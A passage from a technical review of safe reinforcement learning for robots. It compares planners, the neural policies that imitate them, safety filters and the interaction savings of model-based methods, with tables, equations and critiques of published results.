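| PO-MPC without refreshed plans | 697 | 6.4 hours |
| PO-MPC with refreshed plans | 728 | 14.0 hours |
| GEM-MPC without the filter | 739 | 8.3 hours |
| GEM-MPC | 763 | 9.2 hours |

GEM-MPC had the highest average reward and took about a third less time than refreshing the plans. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the time saving is better established than the gain in reward. The share of stored plans that passed the filter soon fell below half and ended at around 20%. The policy still did better with only the filtered plans than with all of them, which suggests that many old plans were useless or harmful as targets.

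The filter depends on the same critic that makes plans go stale, so it lets a bad action through if the critic overestimates that action. Serra-Gomez and Moerland also acknowledge that a single normal distribution may be too simple for some problems. If some plans pass a pillar on the left and others pass it on the right, a policy trained on them may head for the pillar, just like a planner that averages them. The planner can correct such a suggestion during training, but not when the policy runs without it.

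### Reward without a safety constraint

BMPC, TD-M(PC)², PL-MPC and GEM-MPC all learn a dynamics model, plan with it and train a policy on the plans. As in PLATO, the planner also chooses the actions during training, but it uses a learned model instead of a known one. All four maximise reward without any limit on safety cost. A fall matters only because it reduces the reward, and none of the four studies counts violations during training. MPDP has no safety constraint either, and Henaff and colleagues included collisions only as a negative reward.

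Adding a constraint to the planner would not be enough to make the learned policy safe. PL-MPC gives the most weight to episodes with the highest reward, even if the agent earned that reward by taking a dangerous shortcut. GEM-MPC's filter would keep an old plan that crosses a newly discovered hazard as long as its estimated reward was still high. A safe version would have to include the predicted cost in these weights and filters. Even then, errors in copying the plans could make the policy violate a constraint that every plan satisfies.

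## Does the imitating policy stay as safe as the planner?

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, compared the safety of a planner and a policy that imitates it, using a simulated racing car. A safety filter removed all the planner's violations by correcting its actions, but a neural network trained to imitate the filtered planner broke the track limits in 24 of 360 episodes. Researchers have tried to close this gap by changing the training, leaving a safety margin for the network's errors, and keeping part of the planner running to check the network.

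### How a small error becomes a violation

Suppose a planner steers a robot around a pillar. Half of its plans pass on the left with a steering command of −0.5, and half pass on the right with +0.5. If a network outputs the command s, its average squared error on these examples is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s+0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s-0.5)^2 = s^2 + 0.25$$

The error is smallest at s = 0, where it is 0.25, but this command drives the robot into the pillar. Either safe command has an error of 0.5, so training favours s = 0 even though no plan in the data contains a collision.

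Errors also matter when all the plans agree, because the best plan often lies exactly on a limit. The fastest way to cross a room with a speed limit of 1 metre per second is to drive at that speed. If the network's errors are symmetric, it will exceed the limit about half the time, however small the errors are. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second, a planner that aims for 0.9 metres per second leaves a margin of two standard deviations, and the network exceeds the limit on about 2.3% of steps.

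In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is still about 23 unsafe steps, just inside the usual Safety Gym limit of 25. A margin of four standard deviations would reduce the average to 0.03 unsafe steps per episode, but the robot would have to drive at 0.8. The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed. Networks tend to make their largest errors in unfamiliar states, so large errors may be much more common than under that assumption.

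### Training on the constraints as well as the actions

Squared error treats a deviation towards the pillar and an equal deviation away from it as equally bad. Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020), in *MPC-Net*, replaced it with a loss that includes the constraints. Their planner uses a known model of the robot, and for each state it supplies the ingredients of a function called the *control Hamiltonian*:

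$$\mathcal{H}(x,u) = l(x,u) + \sum_i b\big(h_i(x,u)\big) + \nu^\top g(x,u) + \partial_x V(x)\, f(x,u)$$

Here l is the immediate task penalty for taking action u in state x. The barrier function b raises the penalty as the action approaches a limit h_i ≥ 0, and the multipliers ν penalise violations of conditions of the form g = 0. The last term uses the dynamics f to estimate how the action changes V, the lowest total penalty still achievable. The best action minimises this function, so the network learns by minimising it, without using the planner's actions as labels.

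Carius and colleagues tested the method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The constraints were that a lifted foot exerts no force on the ground and that a foot on the ground does not slip. Policies trained with ordinary cloning learned to stabilise the robot about as quickly as those trained with the new loss, but the new loss consistently led to smaller violations. A policy that breaks these constraints relies on forces that the robot can't produce, and in a physics simulator the robot tended to fall after a few steps under the cloned policy. These constraints concern physical feasibility, so the experiment did not test whether the loss would keep a robot away from people or hazards.

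MPC-Net also addresses the pillar problem. Its policy is a *mixture of experts*, made up of several small networks and a gate that sets each one's weight. One expert can learn to pass the pillar on the left and another on the right. The loss applies to each expert separately, so two bad actions cannot count as good because their average is good. On the robot, the gate used three of the eight available experts for trotting and four for a slow walk, one for each swinging leg. Violations were clearly smaller than with a single network. But the final action is still a weighted average, so the robot would drive into the pillar if the gate gave both experts equal weight.

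### Correcting the policy during training

A simpler idea is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. The difficulty is that the policy then settles on a compromise. Suppose the planner's action is 1, the largest safe action is 0, and the penalty has weight λ. The network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$$

for an action v above the limit, and the minimum is at v = 1/(1+λ). With λ = 10, the action is still 0.09 over the limit, and no finite weight brings it to zero. Larger weights also require smaller training steps, which slows learning.

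Cao and Borrelli keep the two aims apart. Their method starts from a safety filter that can find the safe action nearest to any proposed one, and it alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Take one training step towards the planner's actions.
2. Take several steps that pull the network's own actions towards the nearest safe ones, which the filter recomputes before each step.

After training, the network drives without the filter. The table shows the results on the racetrack. A violation means the car strayed more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or pointed more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

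| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Planner with safety filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Network cloned from the planner | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Network cloned from the filtered planner | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Cloning with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved projection | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The interleaved method cut violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car. It had seven violations in 720 episodes, and five of them came from one of the six training runs. Violations rose to 6% when the filter computed the safe actions only once per round instead of recomputing them. The planner without its filter was less safe than the policy cloned from it, so imitation does not always make a controller less safe.

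Cao and Borrelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions become safe in the training states, but they acknowledge that this theorem does not explain the racing result. The filter had to correct the action in only 6% to 7.5% of states, and because all states share the same network weights, 88% to 95% of each correction changed actions that were already safe. They attribute the gain to the training data. Training used DAgger, so the network's own driving influenced which states entered the dataset, and a safer network collected more useful examples. To check this, they trained fresh networks by plain cloning on the final datasets. Networks trained on data from interleaved runs had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for those trained on data from plain runs.

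The method produces a safer policy, but training is still unsafe. For the first 90 of 300 rounds, nearly every test episode contained a violation, regardless of the method. Cao and Borrelli therefore still consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback.

### Planning with a margin for imitation error

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, reversed the order of the problem. They first decide how large an imitation error to tolerate, and then design a planner that stays safe despite it. With a known model, the procedure is as follows:

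1. Choose a largest allowed error η for each action.
2. Tighten the planner's constraints so that its plans remain safe even if every action is wrong by up to η.
3. Train a network on the planner's actions.
4. Run the network from randomly chosen starting states and check that its error stays below η at every step.
5. If too many runs fail the check, train again.

If the error never exceeds η, the network inherits the planner's guarantee. The check covers only a sample of runs, so Hertneck and colleagues use *Hoeffding's inequality* to draw a conclusion about the rest. If a share μ̃ of p runs pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the true probability μ of passing satisfies

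$$\mu \;\ge\; \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe, an engineer needs about 26,500 runs without a failure. If one run in 200 fails, the number rises to about 106,000. The formula behind these figures is conservative, and an exact calculation requires only 459 runs if none fail. But in every run, the slow planner must solve its problem at each step for comparison. The guarantee also applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, and it still allows up to 1% of runs to be unsafe.

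The choice of η is a trade-off. A small η may be impossible for the network to achieve, while a large one forces the planner to keep far from every limit. Like the tubes of Nath and colleagues, the margin also has to widen along the plan. In the formulation of Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the margin after n steps is

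$$\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}\; L_u\, \epsilon$$

where ε is the allowed action error, L_u limits how far an action error can shift the next state, and L limits how much the gap between two states can grow in one step. With L = 1.1, L_u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the margin after 20 steps is 0.57, or 57 times the action error. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that some feedback controller can bring neighbouring paths back together. If the gap shrinks by 10% per step, the margin can never exceed ten times its value after one step.

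Alsmeier and colleagues accept larger margins to get a certificate that does not depend on random tests. The certificate relies on limits to how fast the planner's action and the network's action can change from one state to the next, so if the network's error is small at a training state, it can't be much larger close by. Suppose both actions change by at most 5 units per unit of distance, the error at the training states is 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.05. Then every possible state must lie within 0.004 of a training state, because 0.01 + (5 + 5) × 0.004 = 0.05. On a regular grid with four state variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, that takes 125⁴ points, or about 244 million. They tested their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. For a robot with 24, such a grid would be far too large to use.

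The argument also fails at the pillar, where a tiny change in position can switch the planner's action from −0.5 to +0.5. Alsmeier and colleagues relax the condition by requiring the action to change smoothly only near the paths the controlled system follows.

These guarantees are also relative to the model. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, note that model predictive control in general can guarantee that the constraints hold for a particular model of the environment. For a robot arm, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, divided the planner's tolerance between model errors and imitation errors. If the planner can tolerate a total disturbance of 5 units and the model may be wrong by 4, the network's imitation error can be at most 1. When an agent has learned its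 model from a few thousand steps, the model's error may use up all the tolerance, leaving none for the network.

Even a good network can fail the check. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a controller from 2020 that had difficulty passing validation at high probability levels, but worked well and ran 200 times faster than the planner. A failed check does not prove that a controller is unsafe, since an error above η may happen far from any limit.

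### Returning control to the planner

An engineer can keep the planner in reserve for situations that the network has not learned, so the network need not be accurate everywhere. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) estimate the network's uncertainty by running the same input through it several times, using *dropout* to switch off different random connections each time. As with an ensemble, widely differing outputs suggest an input unlike the training data. A separate output of the network estimates the uncertainty due to noise and incomplete sensor information. When the total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the planner takes over.

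Lee and colleagues search for the threshold with the highest score, giving one point for every step under the network's control and a large bonus for completing the task. If completing the task were the only aim, the best threshold would be zero, because the planner performs better than the network. In one test, a network balanced a pole on a cart, and the simulator suddenly reduced the cart's mass by 70% to 90%. In another, a network used only camera images to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale car around a track at 5 metres per second, and an obstacle appeared that was not in the training data. With the learned thresholds, the planner regained control in time to keep the pole from falling and to avoid the obstacle.

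However, the researchers set each threshold by repeatedly exposing the system to the disturbance it would later face, so the tests don't show how it would respond to a different one. They also found that the uncertainty in the driving simulator rose much later than ideal, and at a higher speed the planner might have had too little time to react. The image tests with the cart and pole were sensitive to the size of the new object and, until they switched to greyscale, to its colour.

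Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of danger. A network trained on thousands of examples of driving at the speed limit may have very low uncertainty about its action and still exceed the limit half the time. Handover therefore doesn't prevent small errors in familiar situations, though it does protect against unfamiliar ones.

### Filtering the policy's actions

A safety filter checks every action, however certain the network is. Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues, in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, used one to control a simulated robot arm with flexible links, which bend and oscillate as the arm moves. The arm had to reach a target without hitting a wall or the ground. A network learned from the planner through DAgger, using 600 demonstrations. At each step the filter solves a small planning problem:

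$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{NN}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the constraints and a final state at rest}$$

where u_NN is the network's proposed action. If the arm can take that action and still come to a stop safely, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it chooses the closest action that allows a safe stop. The published version has a few further terms that keep the calculation stable.

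The filter needs less computation than the planner because it doesn't have to find a good way to the target. It uses a shorter prediction horizon and a cruder model, with one flexible segment per link, compared with three in the planner's model and ten in the simulated arm. The network and filter together took about an eighth of the planner's computing time. The filter greatly reduced the number of violations, but the arm ended up further from its targets.

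The filter works best when the actions it receives need little correction. Mamedov and colleagues also applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that they had trained without any penalty for collisions. The filter had to change many of SAC's actions, which made performance considerably worse, and some violations remained. The imitating network's actions needed less correction because it had learned from a planner that respects the constraints. When the researchers made the links 10% less stiff, the unfiltered network had twice as many violations because its training examples no longer suited the arm. Even the planner had a few violations, since it still used the old stiffness, and a filter with a wrong model can make the same kind of error.

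### Choosing between a planner and a policy

Some systems with a learned model keep two sources of actions and choose between them at every step. In SPOWL, by Latyshev and colleagues, the policy trains with a Lagrangian method on learned estimates of reward and cost, not by imitating plans. A separate planner looks three steps ahead in a world model. The agent takes the planner's action only if the critics estimate that it brings at least as much reward as the policy's action and no more cost. Otherwise it takes the policy's action.

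More than 60% of the actions came from the planner, but whether the planner or the policy worked better depended on the task. The planner was more useful when the robot had to push an object past hazards. For the four-legged Doggo, whose movements are hard to predict, the policy learned faster on its own. On the Point robot's Goal task, SPOWL reached a reward of 26.9 with a cost of 1.5 per episode after five million steps. TD-MPC2, which plans without a safety constraint, had a reward of 27.5 and a cost of 52.3.

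SPOWL was much less safe during training. Its average cost rate of 1.33% amounts to about 66,500 unsafe steps over the run. Latyshev and colleagues name early violations as the method's most notable limitation. The comparison between planner and policy depends on critics that learn from the same experience, so it offers little protection before the agent has encountered the hazards.

*Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, also uses a learned world model, but it switches between two policies, a *control actor* that pursues reward and a *safe actor* that keeps the cost down. Before each action, the agent simulates several steps under the control actor. If the predicted cost exceeds the budget, the safe actor takes over. The safe actor learns partly by imitating the control actor, which ignores safety. A *discriminator* network learns to tell the two actors' actions apart, and the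 safe actor is trained both to reduce the predicted cost and to make its actions hard to distinguish from the control actor's. The imitation therefore keeps the safe actor working on the task, and its safety comes from the cost term.

Using only camera images, the method had almost no violations by the end of training on two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary. However, the agent never checks whether the safe actor can escape a danger that the agent has predicted. That may matter little when the robot only has to turn back from a fixed boundary, but a fast vehicle heading for a wall might already be unable to stop.

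ConstrainedZero, by contrast, does train a policy on safe plans. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, adapted the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero to problems with a limit on the probability of failure. The agent searches a tree of possible futures with a known simulator. One network learns to imitate the search, to predict the future reward and to estimate the probability of failing later in the episode. If an action has an immediate failure probability p and the network predicts a later failure probability p′, the search combines them as

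$$p + \delta(1-p)\,p'$$

where δ sets the weight of later failures. With p = 1%, p′ = 5% and δ = 1, the total is 5.95%. The search rejects actions above a threshold, which it relaxes when the options in a situation are riskier than expected. This adjustment proved essential. A version with a fixed threshold failed in 66% of episodes on one task and 69% on another.

Moss and colleagues also tested the imitating policy without any search, which directly tests how much imitation reduces safety. Each controller ran for 100 episodes per task.

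| Task | Failure limit | Failures with search | Failures with policy alone | Reward with search | Reward with policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position with noisy sensors | 1% | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 12.88 |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | 1% | 0% | 0% | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 6% | 2.62 | 2.45 |

Removing the search reduced the reward slightly and made no measurable difference to safety. The test is small, though, and even zero failures in 100 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, far too high for real aircraft. The tasks also suit imitation unusually well because the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as climb, descend or stay level, and the network gives each one a probability. If half the plans climb and half descend, the network learns a probability of 50% for each and picks one. A network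 that outputs a single steering command would average the two and stay level.

### What the planner contributes at run time

The systems differ in where their model comes from and in how much of the planning continues after training.

| System | Dynamics model | Policy imitates a planner? | What runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-Net | Known | Yes, through the planner's objective | Policy |
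| Interleaved projection | Known | Yes | Policy |
| Robust MPC with an error margin | Known | Yes | Policy |
| Uncertainty-based handover | Known for the pole, learned for the car | Yes | Policy, with planner in reserve |
| Filter for the flexible arm | Known, but simplified | Yes | Policy and filter |
| SPOWL | Learned | No | Policy and planner |
| Nightmare Dreamer | Learned | No | Two policies and the world model |
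| ConstrainedZero | Known | Yes | Policy and search, or policy alone |

Only the driving test by Lee and colleagues combined a learned dynamics model with a policy that imitates a planner, and that planner had no explicit limit on safety cost. So none of these studies shows how safe a policy would be after imitating a constrained planner that uses a learned model.

Without a planner or filter, nothing checks an action against the constraints before the robot executes it. The limits are also fixed in the network's weights, so if an engineer closes off part of a room, an imitating policy needs new examples and more training, while a planner needs only the new boundary. The network of Mamedov and colleagues avoids some of this retraining by taking the wall's position as an input, but that works only for changes the designer anticipated.

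Keeping the planner takes computing time. On ANYmal, one planner update took 38 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the network's 0.125. A robot that acts 50 times a second could therefore run the network but not the planner. Handover saves energy because the planner rarely runs, but the robot still needs a computer fast enough to run it in an emergency. Lee and colleagues' method also has to evaluate the network several times per action to measure its uncertainty.

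A filter needs less computation than a planner because it examines only actions close to the proposed one. On the racetrack, it tried 57 actions and predicted 15 steps for each, for a total of 855 predictions per decision. The sampling planner of Liu and colleagues could need about 128,000. When the filter corrected the racing planner, it removed every violation and added about 1% to the lap time. For a robot with enough computing power, that slowdown is worth accepting, provided that the filter's model is accurate near the limits.

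## How much interaction do model-based methods save?

In published comparisons, constrained agents with a learned model needed four to several hundred times fewer environment steps than model-free ones. The largest ratios come from experiments in which the two agents also differed in other ways, such as their safety limits. Adding a model to an existing model-free algorithm reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 4 to 20. Shorter training usually means fewer violations in total, but a model alone does not make each step safer.

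### The largest reported saving

On the Point robot's Goal task, Liu and colleagues' agent converged after 5,000 random steps and 5,000 planned steps. TRPO-Lagrangian, the model-free baseline, needed 4 million steps. In an early version of their paper, they reported a 40-fold saving, but 4 million is 400 times the total of 10,000 steps and 800 times the 5,000 planned steps. In the 2021 workshop version, they give no ratio and say only that the saving is several orders of magnitude.

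The baseline could not learn in 10,000 steps because it collected 30,000 steps before each policy update. The model-based agent had converged before the baseline's first update. In 4 million steps, the baseline made only about 133 updates. Smaller batches might have narrowed the gap, but they would have made the updates noisier.

Liu and colleagues also gave the model-based agent easier inputs, replacing the simulated lidar with relative coordinates and removing some noisy sensor readings, and they tuned the robots' actuators by hand. The baselines came from the official Safety Gym code, and the paper does not specify whether they received the same inputs. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

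The difference in safety limits favours the baseline. The model-free methods were allowed 10 unsafe steps per episode, while the planner rejected every plan with a predicted violation. When Liu and colleagues lowered the model-free limit on a harder layout, the reward of both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian fell sharply. The ratio of 400 is therefore a poor measure of what the model contributes, but the saving is probably still large, since the planner would need 40 times fewer steps even if the easier inputs accounted for a factor of ten.

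The table shows violations in the first 10,000 training steps for the robust planner and two planners that subtracted a penalty for predicted violations. All three used the same kind of learned model. Level 2 has more obstacles than level 1.

| Task | Robust planner | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
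| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The workshop version has the same figures. Both versions leave out the model-free methods, on the grounds that their totals were several orders of magnitude higher. As a rough estimate, TRPO-Lagrangian would have had 40,000 unsafe steps if it had kept exactly to its limit for 4,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. That is 2,500 times the robust planner's 16. The longer training accounts for a factor of 400, and the higher rate of violations for a factor of only about 6.

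On level 2, the Point robot's planner was unsafe on 2.3% of its steps, more than twice the 1% limit for model-free methods. If a baseline kept to that limit, the planner's advantage over it there would come entirely from needing fewer steps.

### The same algorithm with and without a model

Two studies compared an agent that learns from real episodes with one that learns mostly from episodes generated by its model. Both agents update their policies in the same way, which makes the effect of the model easier to isolate. Neither study used a planner or imitation.

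*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) adds a model to CPO. The method, CMBPO, trains an ensemble of seven networks and starts imagined episodes from states the robot has visited. These episodes last about five to seven steps at first, and each ends when the accumulated disagreement between the networks passes a limit. If the average disagreement rises, the algorithm adds more real data to the training batch.

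CMBPO was tested on three simulated running tasks with a cost limit of 10. In the first, a four-legged ant had to keep its distance from walls. In the second, the two-legged HalfCheetah had to keep its distance from an object moving ahead of it. In the third, the ant ran in a circle inside a safe corridor. CMBPO matched the model-free methods' reward with 10 to 20 times fewer environment steps. The next table shows the total safety cost each method accumulated before it produced a policy that met the limit and earned a set reward.

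| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant near walls | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
| HalfCheetah behind object | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
| Ant in a circle | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

Adding the model to CPO cut the total cost by a factor of more than 20 with the ant, but by less than half with HalfCheetah. If CMBPO used a tenth of the steps with HalfCheetah, its cost per step was almost six times as high as CPO's. Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training than the safe baselines. They ran CMBPO four times but each baseline only twice, and they gave the model the formula for the safety cost instead of having it learn one.

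Their theory explains why a model can make individual updates less safe. The true change in cost after an update can differ from the change estimated in the model by at most

$$\frac{4\delta}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\right)\right]$$

Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, and ε_m is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. The factor δ is the most that one step can change the model's estimate of the total cost. With δ = 1, γ = 0.97 and both errors at 0.05, the bound is about 33, which is practically the highest discounted cost possible, so it gives no protection. If the policy changes only a tenth as much, the bound falls to about 2.3. An inaccurate model therefore requires smaller policy updates. In practice, CMBPO limits average errors instead of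 the largest ones, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, added a model to PPO-Lagrangian. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and collect data.
2. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the data.
3. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier on imagined episodes.
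4. Check the new policy in every model. If it has improved in enough of them, return to step 3. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Short imagined episodes make a policy look safer than it is, because they leave out the cost of later steps. If an imagined episode is a tenth as long as a real one, a cost limit of 18 should become 1.8. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that this proportional limit still led to violations, because the model's errors also affected the estimated cost, so they multiplied the original limit by a smaller factor, β, which they chose by experiment. Setting β too small reduced the reward, much as too wide a safety margin does in a planner.

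Jayant and Bhatnagar tested their method on the Point and Car robots' Goal tasks, using 15 hazards instead of 10, over eight training runs. It reached PPO-Lagrangian's final reward after 450,000 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian took about 2 million. They describe this as a three- to fourfold reduction in steps, and report about 60% fewer violations by the time each method had converged.

Violations fell less than the number of steps. By these rounded figures, the model-based agent took 22% as many steps and had 40% as many violations, so its rate per step was almost twice as high. Even if it took a third as many steps, its rate would be 20% higher. The agent caused less harm in total because it finished sooner. The rate was likely higher in part because the early phase, which is the most dangerous, makes up a larger share of a short run.

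Some tasks were too hard for these models. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, CMBPO performed poorly, which Zanger and colleagues attribute partly to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings. Jayant and Bhatnagar used inputs adapted for model learning but still had trouble with the four-legged Doggo. They point out that a cautious agent sees less of the environment than a reckless one, so its model learns from less varied data.

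### Fewer steps or safer steps?

A planner can use the same model with or without a safety constraint, so the effect of the model can be separated from the effect of the constraint. Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on two small control problems in *Guided Safe Shooting*. Their simplest planner draws 100 random sequences of ten actions and runs each through a learned dynamics model. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted safety cost and uses the reward only to break ties.

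Another planner uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method, to search over small neural networks that choose the actions. It sorts the networks into a grid by how the system behaves under each one, and keeps only the safest network found so far in each cell, breaking ties by higher reward. This preserves many ways of solving the task, so the search is less likely to settle on one too early.

In the Acrobot task, the agent swings a double pendulum and earns more reward the higher its tip rises. But every step with the tip above a certain height is unsafe, so the constraint conflicts with the reward. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach a reward of 1.6, its average reward in the second half of training, and its share of unsafe steps.

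| Method | Steps to a reward of 1.6 | Later reward | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with constraint | 1,600 | 1.35 | 1.1% |
| MAP-Elites with constraint | 1,360 | 1.64 | 1.1% |
| Random search without constraint | 1,280 | 2.07 | 24.8% |
| MAP-Elites without constraint | 1,120 | 2.12 | 25.6% |
| CPO | 87,000 | 0.94 | 5.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24,000 | 0.94 | 3.7% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 37,000 | 1.02 | 4.2% |

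The planners without a constraint learned at least as quickly as those with one but spent about a quarter of their time in the unsafe region. The saving in steps therefore came from planning with the model, and the constraint made those steps safer.

The planner's safety advantage over model-free learning was smaller early in training. Over the first 15% of training, the constrained MAP-Elites planner was unsafe on 2.5% of steps and PPO-Lagrangian on 4.0%. At those rates, the planner would have had about 33 unsafe steps before reaching a reward of 1.6, and PPO-Lagrangian about 960. PPO-Lagrangian's total is about 29 times as high because it needed about 18 times as many steps to reach that reward and its rate of unsafe steps was 1.6 times as high.

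The step counts for the model-free methods and the constrained random search do not show how long each took to learn a policy that reliably earned a reward of 1.6. Their average reward later in training was well below 1.6, so they can only have reached that level briefly.

The other task was to swing up a single pendulum without passing through a range of unsafe angles. The constrained planners needed about 2,000 steps to reach the chosen reward, compared with 22,000 to 161,000 for the model-free methods, which again did not sustain it. The planners were unsafe on 0.4% to 0.6% of steps and the model-free methods on 1.3% to 2.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap. In both tasks, Paolo and colleagues gave the planners the correct reward and cost functions, so the agent had to learn only the dynamics.

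They also tested the robust planner of Liu and colleagues. It did well on Acrobot, with slightly more reward and 2.0% unsafe steps, but earned a poor reward on the pendulum. The planner had only 20 action sequences to choose from, while Liu and colleagues had used 500 per round, so the poor result may be due to the settings rather than the method.

### A force limit at every step

A robot that assembles parts has to touch them without pressing too hard. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned model on three such tasks: inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. A simulated robot arm has to complete each task without the force at its wrist exceeding 5 or 10 newtons.

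They used a safety filter called CAP, which is unrelated to the uncertainty penalty of the same name by Ma and colleagues. The robot's controller works like a spring that pulls the hand towards a target position. Along each axis, the force is approximately

$$W = c + m\,a$$

where a is the policy's action, m depends on the stiffness of the spring, and c depends on the hand's current position, speed and previous command. To keep the force between −b and b, the filter restricts the action to

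$$\frac{-b-c}{m} \le a \le \frac{b-c}{m}$$

If c = 2, m = 4 and b = 3, the action may be at most 0.25, so the filter reduces a proposed action of 0.8 to 0.25. It also limits how fast the hand may approach a surface, since a fast approach can cause a sharp impact. These calculations take less than a millisecond because the filter doesn't need a search or a learned model.

CAP-WM combines the filter with the planner of TD-MPC2, which looks three steps ahead in a learned world model. The planner has no hard force constraint. It proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the world model learns to predict what happens after the correction. CAP-PPO is a model-free version with the same filter. Bagci and colleagues compared both with CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO) and a PID-Lagrangian method. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the robot completed the task without exceeding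 5 newtons.

| Method | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FOCOPS | 25.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| TD-MPC2 without filter | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CAP-PPO | 78.0% | 94.7% | 61.4% |
| CAP-WM | 98.1% | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Without the filter, TD-MPC2 completed the tasks in 95% to 99% of episodes but nearly always exceeded the force limit. With the filter, neither CAP-PPO nor CAP-WM exceeded the limit in any of the 640 test episodes per task. The filter therefore accounts for the safety of both methods. The world model's advantage over CAP-PPO is less certain than it appears in the table, because in separate tests of three training runs on the nut task, CAP-PPO succeeded in 87.6% of episodes on average and CAP-WM in 89.9%.

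The world-model agents trained for at most 0.96 million steps on the peg, 1.92 million on the gear and 2.88 million on the nut. The model-free agents had about four times as many steps on each task. However, Bagci and colleagues fixed these budgets in advance by running 32 copies of the simulation for the world model and 128 for the model-free methods. They did not measure how many steps each method needed to reach the same success rate.

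Only the world-model agents had a depth camera at the wrist, and much of their saving on peg insertion may come from the camera rather than the model. In one training run with the camera, CAP-WM succeeded on 98.1% of insertions after 0.96 million steps. In one run without it, CAP-WM succeeded on 85.2% after 3.2 million steps, not far below CAP-PPO's 3.81 million.

The constrained baselines also had a different objective, which was to limit the total excess force over an episode rather than the force at every moment. On the nut task, that limit was 6.64 newton-seconds. FOCOPS averaged 2.24 newton-seconds in the test, well within its limit, yet it exceeded 5 newtons in 638 of 640 episodes. It therefore failed to respect the force limit mostly because its objective limited an average rather than the force at every step.

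Two further details favour CAP-WM. First, Bagci and colleagues set the proportional and derivative terms in the PID-Lagrangian baseline to zero, which removes the corrections that Stooke and colleagues had introduced and leaves an ordinary Lagrangian method. Second, the filter read the controller's exact settings, which changed between episodes, from the simulator. When it used standard values instead, CAP-WM's safe success rate on the peg task fell from 97.6% to 32.4%. On a real robot, engineers would have to measure these settings accurately.

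### The comparisons side by side

The next table lists the main results. Those from Paolo and colleagues are for the Acrobot task, and those from Bagci and colleagues are for the peg task with the 5-newton limit.

| Study | Performance compared | Steps with a model | Steps without a model | Violations, with and without a model | Parts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Convergence on the Point robot's Goal task | 10,000 | 4 million (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 16 in 10,000 steps; no total for the baseline | Learned model, constrained planner |
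| Zanger and colleagues | Equal reward on three running tasks | 10 to 20 times fewer | Totals not listed (CPO, PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian) | Total cost of 18,000–107,000, against 100,000–2.4 million | Learned model |
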